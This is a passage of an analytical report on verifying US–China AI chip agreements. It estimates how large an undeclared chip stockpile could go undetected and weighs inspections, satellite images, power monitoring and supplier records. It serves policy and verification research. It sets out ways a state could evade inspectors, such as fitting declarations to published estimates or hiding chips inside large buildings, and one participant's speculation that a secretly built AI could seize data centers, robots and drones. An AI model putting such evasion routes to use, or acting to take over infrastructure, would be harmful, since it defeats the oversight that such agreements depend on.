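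Newer evidence on smuggling hasn't made a hidden stock easier to detect. If Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e replaces ChinaTalk's 452,000, the central estimate for the stock rises to about 2.0 million, and the detection limit rises from 1.36 million to about 1.5 million.

The limit for domestic output, which applies when inspectors already know how many chips the country imported, is 540,000 H100e. This is slightly more than ChinaTalk's figure of 499,000 H100e for all the Ascend 910Cs Huawei had made, so a declaration that omitted all those chips would have a slightly more than 5% chance of passing.

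The ±5% in the last row is a 90% interval. If "within 5%" is instead taken to mean a standard error of 5%, the limit rises from 180,000 to 300,000 H100e.

### When errors are lopsided or grow with the stock

The interval for China extends about 920,000 H100e above the central estimate but only 440,000 below it. This asymmetry doesn't change the detection limit if the errors don't depend on the size of the stock. Inspectors raise the alarm when the estimate exceeds the declared stock by 440,000, and the state has to hide another 920,000 before the alarm sounds 95% of the time, so the limit is still 1.36 million. If inspectors ignored the asymmetry and set the alarm at half the interval's width, 680,000, the limit would rise to 1.6 million.

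Errors that grow with the stock are a bigger problem. An analyst who misjudges a yield or a detection rate by 30% is wrong by more chips when there are more chips to count. The limit then depends on the ratio between the two ends of the interval:

smallest detectable stockpile = declared stock × (upper end ÷ lower end − 1)

If errors are independent, inspectors can reliably detect an undeclared stockpile only when a state holds at least about twice what it declares (2.74 million divided by 1.38 million). A state that declares 1.8 million H100e could therefore hide nearly another 1.8 million. If errors are fully correlated, the ratio is 2.6, and the same state could hide up to 2.9 million.

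A simulation can check these limits. The analyst fixes the declaration and the hidden stock, draws thousands of random errors, calculates the outside estimate each one would produce, and counts how often the alarm sounds. The next table gives the alarm rates such a simulation would approach for a declaration of 1.8 million. One column uses bell-shaped errors of constant size, the other lognormal errors that grow with the stock. With 10,000 draws, the simulated rates would usually be within one percentage point of these.

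| Hidden stock (H100e) | Alarm rate, constant errors | Alarm rate, proportional errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 500,000 | 33% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 78% | 68% |
| 1,360,000 | 95% | 85% |
| 1,770,000 | over 99% | 95% |

Assuming constant errors makes little difference for small stockpiles. But for a stockpile of 1.36 million chips, inspectors who made that assumption would expect to miss one case in 20 and would actually miss one in seven.

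### Could intelligence agencies get within 5%?

Governments have sources that public analysts lack. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that intelligence agencies in the United States and China could probably estimate each other's chip stock to within 5% quite easily. He is considering a deal in which each country destroys a fraction of its chips once AI reaches some level of capability. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has been destroyed much more easily than they can monitor what a working chip does, but each side has to know roughly how many chips the other started with.

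Greenblatt doesn't expect either country to start hiding chips until quite late, so ordinary business records should exist. He adds that the estimates would improve if the agencies made a serious effort and if governments tried to prove their own numbers during negotiations.

One critic replies that this is plausible, even likely, but hard to be confident about. Public estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by about 50%, and the critic doubts that American or Chinese agencies will do better than independent researchers in the next few years. Both governments could open their records, but each might reasonably distrust documents from the other country's chipmakers. A deal negotiated in a hurry would leave little time to resolve these doubts.

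SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's figures for Huawei's Ascend 910C alone differ by roughly 270,000 H100e, or 15% of the estimated stock inside China.

Greenblatt's argument about records is also weaker for China than for the United States, because smugglers have been hiding chips for years. Even if agencies knew the rest of China's stock exactly, they would have to estimate the smuggled part to within about 90,000 H100e, or 20% of ChinaTalk's figure, to get the total within 5%. The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling is more than five times the bottom. Beijing might be able to produce better numbers, since Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is legal inside China. An estimate within 5% therefore seems achievable if China cooperates, but the public evidence gives little reason to think it would be easy otherwise.

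China would have much better public data for checking the United States, but the U.S. stock is far larger. If the United States holds 72% of the world's 20 million H100e, an estimate accurate to within 5% would have a detection limit of 1.4 million H100e, more than three-quarters of China's stock.

Whether 5% is good enough also depends on how many chips the deal requires each side to destroy:

share of stock left = 1 − share of counted chips destroyed × share of stock counted

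If inspectors miss 5% of the stock and the state destroys half of what they counted, it keeps 52.5% of its chips, close to the intended 50%. If it destroys 90% of the counted chips, it keeps 14.5% instead of 10%. The critic makes the same point and concludes that deeper cuts require more confidence in the count. For a ±5% estimate, the detection limit is a hidden share of 10%. A state that hid that much and destroyed 90% of the rest would keep 19%, almost twice what the deal allowed.

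### What amount matters

AI chips have no agreed significant quantity. The IAEA could start from the amount of plutonium needed for one bomb, but a stock of chips has no such threshold. More chips let a state train larger models, train them faster or run more copies.

The lowest figures come from research on verification. Baker and colleagues want oversight of any use of thousands of chips over several months. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together, even if each group looked too small to matter, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers.

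Policy analysts have accepted larger numbers in other settings. When the United States was considering chip exports to the Gulf states, Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that exporting tens of thousands of chips over two to three years would be a manageable risk if the main aim was to keep the most advanced AI development in the United States. It noted that earlier rules would have allowed the largest American companies to each install more than 320,000 H100e in a single country by 2027. Those chips would have belonged to companies the US government trusted, so a rival's secret stock of the same size would be more worrying.

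An undeclared stockpile can also be compared with legal thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. The next table shows how long each amount of computing power would take to reach 10²⁶ operations if the chips worked as one cluster at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, which scattered chips might not achieve. The middle column gives the accuracy that an estimate of China's stock would need to detect each amount reliably.

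| Amount | H100e | 90% interval needed | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group in Scher and Thiergart's example | 5,000 | ±0.14% | 19 months |
| A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | ±2.8% | 29 days |
| Detection limit of a ±5% estimate | 180,000 | ±5% | 16 days |
| Carnegie Endowment's benchmark | 320,000 | ±9% | 9 days |
| Colossus 2, the largest AI data center by computing power | 1,112,000 | ±31% | 3 days |
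| Detection limit of ChinaTalk's estimate | 1,360,000 | ±37% | 2 days |

A public estimate of China's stock could miss more computing power than there is in Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, whose size comes from Epoch AI's database of data centers. Even an estimate accurate to within 5% could miss enough computing power for a training run to exceed the old American threshold in just over two weeks.

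*AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the most detailed attempt to estimate how much hidden computing power an agreement could tolerate. In its recommended course, Plan A, the United States and China jointly control new chips and move existing ones to data centers that both can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group expects the two governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

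A stockpile equal to 1.5% of China's current stock would be 27,000 H100e. Detecting it would require a national estimate with an interval of ±0.75%, about 50 times narrower than ChinaTalk's. Plan A doesn't depend on such an estimate, because most chips are in data centers too large to hide and inspectors would trace the rest through chipmakers' customer records.

The group estimates with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A reader quotes this estimate in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The median is about 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. That is close to ChinaTalk's detection limit of 1.36 million, but the scenario has a much larger world stock, about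 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. A hidden 1.36 million would be nearly 7% of today's 20 million, or about five times the top of the group's range.

How large an undeclared stockpile must be to matter also depends on how many chips everyone else is allowed to keep. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors argues that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little under Plan A, because the monitored projects would have so many more. Under a stricter agreement that dismantled the chip industry, the same project might have no serious rival. It could spend a decade improving its algorithms while negotiations over restarting AI development continued.

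Another participant in that discussion is less worried, putting the chance that spies would find such a project above 70%. They think neither government would try it if both feared AI enough to destroy their own factories. They also argue that a secretly built AI would be more dangerous under Plan A, because it could take over the large data centers, robots and drones the plan allows. In a world with little computing power, it would have to build these first, and others would notice.

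The participants mainly disagree about whether a hidden AI would need a large industrial base to be dangerous. In a world with few other computers, a stockpile of 100,000 chips matters less if the AI would need that base, and more if better algorithms alone could make it dangerous. A government therefore has to choose its significant quantity for a particular agreement, and a number suited to Plan A could be too high for a ban.

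### Old chips, new chips and growth

The detection limits discussed so far apply to chips that already exist when an agreement begins. Scher and Thiergart propose locating these chips at a starting date, through declarations and inspections, and then monitoring them. Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factory onward and could count them there. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies mainly on chipmakers' sales records to find existing chips.

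Suppose inspectors know the opening stock with a σ of 410,000 H100e and later count 5 million H100e of new production with a σ of 1%, or 50,000. The combined σ is about 413,000, so almost all the error comes from the opening stock. Better factory monitoring would hardly reduce the total error, but it would stop the old error from growing.

Without monitoring, a larger stockpile could go unnoticed as China's chip stock grows. The next table assumes that China's counted stock doubles every year and that its 90% interval stays at 75% of the central estimate. It also tracks a hypothetical stockpile of 1 million H100e that the state hid at the end of 2025 and never added to.

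| End of year | Counted stock (H100e) | Detection limit, no monitoring | Detection limit, all new chips counted | Old hidden stock as a share of counted stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.8 million | 1.4 million | 1.4 million | 56% |
| 2026 | 3.6 million | 2.7 million | 1.4 million | 28% |
| 2027 | 7.2 million | 5.4 million | 1.4 million | 14% |
| 2028 | 14.4 million | 10.8 million | 1.4 million | 7% |

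By the end of 2028, a state without monitoring could hide six times China's present stock. Monitoring would limit the amount it could reliably hide to the old 1.4 million, which by then would be a tenth of its declared chips.

Chips also become less useful as they age. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that developers have trained leading models on a given chip generation for roughly four years. A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion thinks most GPUs break after about five years of use. A hidden project that could not get new chips could therefore run for only a limited time, although chips in storage would wear out more slowly.

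Better algorithms work in the other direction. They allow the same chips to train a more capable model, so an undeclared stockpile can become more dangerous even as it shrinks as a share of the total. Astral Codex Ten gives this as a reason not to make Plan A last too long, because once ordinary academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, neither side can be sure that the other isn't hiding one.

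A production freeze removes the benefit of growth because the declared stock stays the same size, and in the deal Greenblatt describes, it shrinks. If a state with 1.8 million H100e hid 180,000 and destroyed 90% of the rest, its hidden chips would outnumber its declared ones.

### A declaration fitted to the estimate

The calculations so far assume that the state doesn't know the outside estimate when it chooses its declaration, but ChinaTalk and Epoch AI publish theirs. If China declared 1.82 million H100e, its declaration would match ChinaTalk's estimate whether it held 1.82 million or 3 million. It could also declare 1.4 million, just inside the interval, and hide even more.

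If a state can copy the estimate into its declaration, the test cannot detect an undeclared stockpile of any size. If ChinaTalk's interval is right and the errors are independent, there is a 5% chance that the true stock exceeds 2.74 million, and the declaration does not change that probability.

Inspectors can keep a state from fitting its declaration to their estimate by collecting the declaration before they reveal their own figure. Two rivals could also exchange sealed figures and open them at the same time. The inspectors' figure has to rest partly on evidence the other side hasn't seen, because a state can reproduce an estimate built from public data.

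A false declaration is harder to reconcile with outside evidence if it has to be detailed. A state that declares only a total has to match one number, while a state that lists its chips by model, location and date has to match many, including some that outsiders may not have estimated yet. New evidence could also show that a declaration was wrong long after the state can no longer change it. Amazon's disclosure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, for example, showed that an earlier outside estimate was wrong.

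### How prior suspicion changes the reading of a gap

When few states cheat, many alarms can be false even if the test's false alarm rate is only 5%. Suppose one state in 20 hides a stockpile large enough for the test to detect 95% of the time. Among 400 states, the test would flag 19 of the 20 that cheat and 19 of the 380 that are honest, so half of the alarms would be false.

Bayes' rule shows how to combine a gap with what inspectors believed beforehand:

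odds of hiding after seeing the gap = odds before × (probability of this gap if hiding ÷ probability if honest)

The table applies it to ChinaTalk's estimate with independent, bell-shaped errors, where σ is about 413,000 H100e. For simplicity, we assume that the state is either honest or hiding 680,000 H100e, and that it made its declaration without knowing the estimate.

| Gap between estimate and declaration (H100e) | Odds multiplied by | Starting from 5% suspicion | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
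|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 1% | 6% | 21% |
| 340,000 | 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 680,000 | 3.9 | 17% | 49% | 79% |
| 1,360,000 | 58 | 75% | 94% | 98% |

A gap of 340,000 H100e is not evidence either way here, because it is halfway between the average gaps for an honest state and a cheating one. A gap of 680,000 is large enough to raise the alarm, but it only multiplies the odds of cheating by about four. An observer who initially put the probability of cheating at 5% should still think the state is probably honest, while a rival who started at 50% should think it is probably cheating.

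In the first row, a declaration that exactly matches the estimate lowers a rival's suspicion that the state is cheating only from 50% to 21%. If the state had seen the estimate before making its declaration, a cheating state would be just as likely to match it as an honest one, so the rival's suspicion should stay at 50%.

The table leaves out a third possible explanation for a gap. A government may not know about chips that its own companies bought from smugglers, so its declaration could be incomplete without being dishonest. This possibility makes a gap weaker evidence of cheating, but the missing chips would still exist and inspectors would still have to find them.

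If the estimate were accurate to within 5%, its σ would be about 55,000 H100e, and a hidden stockpile of 680,000 H100e would create a gap of more than 12σ. An honest state would practically never produce a gap that large, so even observers who began with very different suspicions would reach the same conclusion.

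## Which further data would narrow the interval enough

An estimate of China's chip stock accurate to within 5% would have an interval about 180,000 H100e wide. If the errors are independent, the present interval is more than seven times as wide. The table shows how much this interval would narrow if inspectors knew one or more terms of the balance exactly and the central estimate stayed at 1.82 million.

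| Known exactly | 90% interval (million H100e) | Width (H100e) | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.38 to 2.74 | 1,360,000 | |
| Legal imports | 1.39 to 2.73 | 1,340,000 | 1% |
| Domestic output | 1.55 to 2.72 | 1,170,000 | 14% |
| Smuggled imports | 1.47 to 2.04 | 570,000 | 58% |
| Smuggled imports and domestic output | 1.75 to 1.93 | 175,000 | 87% |

Perfect data on legal imports would barely narrow the interval. Domestic output matters mainly at the bottom of the interval, where it accounts for 62% of the variance, compared with less than 5% at the top. Halving the error in smuggled imports would narrow the interval by 36%, more than twice as much as perfect data on every Chinese chip plant. Meeting the 5% target would require exact figures for both smuggled imports and domestic output.

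### Filings, customs records and importers' sites

Company filings are the easiest data to get, but they mostly improve the estimate of legal imports, which analysts already know best. ChinaTalk attributes most of the error in that estimate to the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before the 2022 export controls. Further estimates from Nvidia's accounts would repeat any mistake about how many of those chips went to China. Nvidia could resolve this uncertainty by releasing its shipment records.

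Customs records also show smuggling, but only a very small part of it. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total. At $30,000 a chip, that is roughly 450 chips, or 0.1% of the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in.

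Import records become much more useful when someone also counts the chips at the importer's sites. Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company under suspicion, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. This mass balance for a single company leaves a residual of 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100e, but doesn't show where the missing chips went.

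Similar counts at a random sample of importers would help narrow the largest unknown in the smuggling estimate, the share of diversion that anyone detects. Epoch AI's range for that share spans a factor of eight, and its whole diversion estimate spans a factor of nine. On a logarithmic scale, everything else contributes a factor of about two. If the counts narrowed the detection range to a factor of two, the smuggling estimate would span a factor of about 2.6. Applying that narrower range to ChinaTalk's central figure would shrink the interval for the whole stock by about 45%.

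These counts would require agreement from the United States and host countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, but not from China. Inspectors would need to visit more than once, because an importer could move its chips after the first visit. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes an order of 2,400 chips, large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia.

ChinaTalk also proposes that cloud companies report their Chinese customers. That would reduce the error in estimates of rented computing, but it would not improve the estimate of chips inside China.

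### Shipment records from memory and packaging suppliers

TSMC and the three large HBM makers know how many packages and memory stacks they shipped to each customer. Their records would replace the prices and market shares analysts must now assume. For China, the records would also show how much foreign material was available for Huawei's chips.

Foreign suppliers' records would still share one source of error with existing estimates, because the customer listed may not be the final user. TSMC helped produce more than three million advanced dies directly for Chinese companies' AI efforts, sometimes in violation of American rules, according to *The H20 Problem*, an article from the Institute for Progress. Many of those dies reached Huawei through another buyer. The records also exclude dies from SMIC and memory from CXMT, so they will become less useful as China makes more of its own components.

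ChinaTalk attributes the error in domestic output mainly to the factors for converting Chinese chips into H100e, so better counts would leave most of that error in place. Analysts could reduce it by buying a few chips of each model and measuring their speed, which requires no agreement with China. If supplier records and chip tests together halved the error in domestic output, the interval for the stock would narrow by about 10%.

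Sharing the records would require consent from the companies and probably from Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. A forum for some of this already exists. *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026) reports that the United States, South Korea, Japan and other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November 2026 and planned joint working groups. It doesn't name Taiwan among the signatories or mention any plan to share shipment records.

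### Power use and satellite images

Satellite images are valuable because their errors depend little on chip prices, yields or smuggling cases, and because collecting them requires nobody's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100e, if nobody is hiding them. A data center of that size usually has cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 100 H100e, the whole data center fits in a 12-meter container.

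The 10 MW limit is based on a single test, in which an image classifier found every data center above that size and missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Four is too few to show that small sites are impossible to find, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

Finding a building also doesn't reveal how many chips are inside. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that 16 H100e draw about 26 kW, including cooling, if the chips are H100s, but about 15 kW if they are efficient newer ones. A site that draws 100 MW could therefore hold between 62,000 and 107,000 H100e. Meter readings would replace guesses about how much power a site uses, but China's utilities would have to provide them, and the chip mix would remain uncertain. The readings would also miss chips in storage, which draw no power.

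Suppose analysts could use satellite images to estimate China's whole stock with a standard error of 25%. If that error were independent of the errors in the existing estimate, combining the two estimates would narrow the interval by about a quarter.

### Wafer and package counts inside plants

Inspectors inside a chip plant could count output directly, ideally at the end of the packaging line, because a count of working packages doesn't depend on an assumed yield. Wafer counts would provide a check, since a large gap between dies made and dies packaged would have to show up as scrap or dies in storage.

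Scher and Thiergart say fewer than 20 plants worldwide make the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could currently build a secret plant able to make such chips, because the process is too large and complex. Counting chips at these plants would therefore cover nearly all new production, but for earlier years inspectors would have to rely on the plants' own records. The counts would also miss smuggled chips and would not correct a mistaken H100e conversion factor.

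China would have to admit inspectors to SMIC's plants and to those that package Huawei's chips. It would have good reason to object to wafer counts in particular, because anyone who knows how many wafers a plant used and how many packages were produced can estimate its yield, which is a commercial secret. Counting only finished packages would reveal less.

### Random checks of declared sites

Once a state has declared its data centers and the chips in each, inspectors can check a random sample of the entries. If a share p of the entries is false, the probability that n checks find at least one is:

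probability of finding a false entry = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 3% are false, 100 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The next table gives the number of checks required for other cases.

| False entries | 90% chance | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 3% | 76 | 99 | 152 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed barely depends on the length of the list, provided the list is much longer than the sample. It depends heavily on the smallest discrepancy that matters. In a declared stock of 1.8 million H100e, a 3% discrepancy is 54,000. To have a 95% chance of finding a discrepancy of only 5,000, inspectors would need about 1,080 checks.

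The entries to check also have to be chosen at random. Checking ten entries at each of ten data centers costs much less than traveling to as many as 100 sites, but if all the false entries are at 3% of the sites, ten visits have only a 26% chance of reaching one of those sites. An inspector who recognizes a false entry only half the time needs about twice as many checks.

Between visits, Scher and Thiergart would use cameras and jointly monitored gates to make sure chips don't leave. They cite the START nuclear arms treaty as a precedent for the gates. Chips could eventually report their own locations, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart expect secure versions to take at least two years to develop.

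This kind of sampling tests only whether the declared entries are accurate, no matter how many of them inspectors check. If a state holds 1.8 million H100e and accurately declares 1 million of them, every check will succeed. The other 800,000 are not on the list, so inspectors cannot sample them.

To test whether the list is complete, inspectors have to start from chips they learned about elsewhere. If Nvidia provided the serial numbers of the chips it sold to Chinese customers, inspectors could draw 100 at random and ask the state to produce them. If it produced all 100, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of those chips were missing. This test would still leave out chips that Nvidia sold to other customers and that were then smuggled into China. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring repair shops and the black market, which could supply serial numbers for some of the smuggled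 chips, though not for a random sample of them.

### Searching for sites that nobody declared

Electricity records can help inspectors find undeclared sites. An energy balance, for example, compares the electricity entering a power line with the readings of the meters downstream. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used these balances to find illegal cannabis farms that were stealing electricity, many of which drew about as much power as 16 H100s. BC Hydro eventually cut theft by more than 80%.

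Sixteen H100s use about 20 times as much electricity as an average American home, and they use it around the clock. Hiding them behind a home's meter would be very difficult, and on a business meter of their own, their constant load would stand out. An evader could instead put them in a factory or large commercial building whose own consumption masks theirs. Meter data would not directly reveal such a site, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts at random. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 H100s this way.

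The table gives Parshall's figures for how many random inspections a year are needed to find at least one hidden site within two years. In the worst case, evaders can hide small groups of chips in very large buildings or factories.

| Training run (operations) | Hidden sites with 16 chips each | Inspections a year for a 95% chance | Worst case, 95% chance | Worst case, 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
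| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 | 52,943 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 | 9,780 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 804 | 1,220 |

Larger projects are easier to find because they need more sites. The 131 sites for a run of 10²⁶ operations would together contain about 2,100 H100s. An estimate of China's national stock could miss hundreds of times that many. For comparison, OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

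These figures assume that every visit to a hidden site finds the chips and that inspectors can trust the meters. Parshall had private evaders in mind, but a government that controls the grid could falsify readings or give a secret site its own generator. The inspections would also require that government to let foreigners into thousands of factories. Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about small sites because they judge each detection method by itself and don't consider random inspections of ordinary businesses. Both conclusions can be right, since the number of sites that inspectors can find depends on how many buildings they may enter.

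### Tracking chips or searching for data centers

Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips from the factory, because chip plants are few and much easier to watch than data centers. They argue that power use would not reveal the 5,000-chip clusters they worry about, because each draws only about 6 MW. Searching for data centers would also waste effort, because more than 80% of the electricity they use goes to work other than AI. Some sites run classified government networks, and no state would readily let inspectors into those.

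This argument is strong for new chips but much weaker for those already in use. China's smuggled chips have left the supply chain, so tracking future production won't add them to the count. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly consider tracking new chips and monitoring known ones manageable, and hidden sites the most likely point of failure. They could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if a state actively concealed its data centers.

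Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, any of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself. Three rely on technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure their power use. The others are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Satellite images only supplement these layers.

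The technical layers need access to the chips, so the search for undeclared chips depends mainly on people. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each missed a secret project half the time, all three would miss it one time in eight, provided their failures were independent. But the project's managers would choose a small, loyal staff who could defeat both the whistleblower program and the interviews, which would make a miss more likely.

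Political obstacles may be harder to overcome than technical ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) describes workable ways to verify some agreements but expects severe political difficulties for detailed rules on mobile AI devices such as weapons. A count limited to data centers avoids much of that problem but omits those devices. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that even the "trustless" verification in Plan A requires each side to trust the initial declarations, the inspectors and the other side's promise not to use inspections for spying.

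China and the United States are far from agreeing to any of this. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), they agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which is a much smaller step than opening a chip plant to inspection.

### What each level of access could support

Each row of the final table adds one source to the data in the rows above it. The table assumes that errors are independent and that the central estimate stays at 1.82 million H100e. The first row comes from published estimates that rest partly on company accounts, and the others depend on assumptions about how well each method would work, so no row is purely measured.

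| Data added | Whose consent | 90% interval (million H100e) | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present public estimates | nobody's | 1.38 to 2.74 | partly measured, from company accounts; smuggling mostly assumed |
| Exact record of legal imports | Nvidia and AMD | 1.39 to 2.73 | assumed: no remaining error |
| Chip counts at importers outside China | United States and host countries | 1.43 to 2.16 | assumed: smuggling range spans a factor of 2.6 |
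| Supplier records and chip tests | suppliers and their governments | 1.57 to 2.11 | assumed: domestic error halved |
| Satellite images | nobody's | 1.59 to 2.09 | assumed: independent estimate with a 25% standard error |
| Counts inside Chinese plants | China | 1.65 to 2.08 | assumed: domestic output known to ±2%, including past years |
| 100 random checks of declared entries | China | 1.77 to 2.1 | assumed: 1.82 million declared and no false entries found |

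The largest improvement comes from counting chips at importers outside China, which doesn't require Chinese consent. Satellite images alone would narrow today's interval by a quarter, but they narrow the interval by only 6% when added to the earlier data, which have already removed most of the error. The random checks raise the bottom of the interval but don't lower the top.

Even the last interval is nearly twice as wide as the 5% target, and almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from smuggled chips. If counts at importers narrowed the smuggling range only to a factor of four, the top of that interval would be about 2.3 million H100e instead of 2.1 million.
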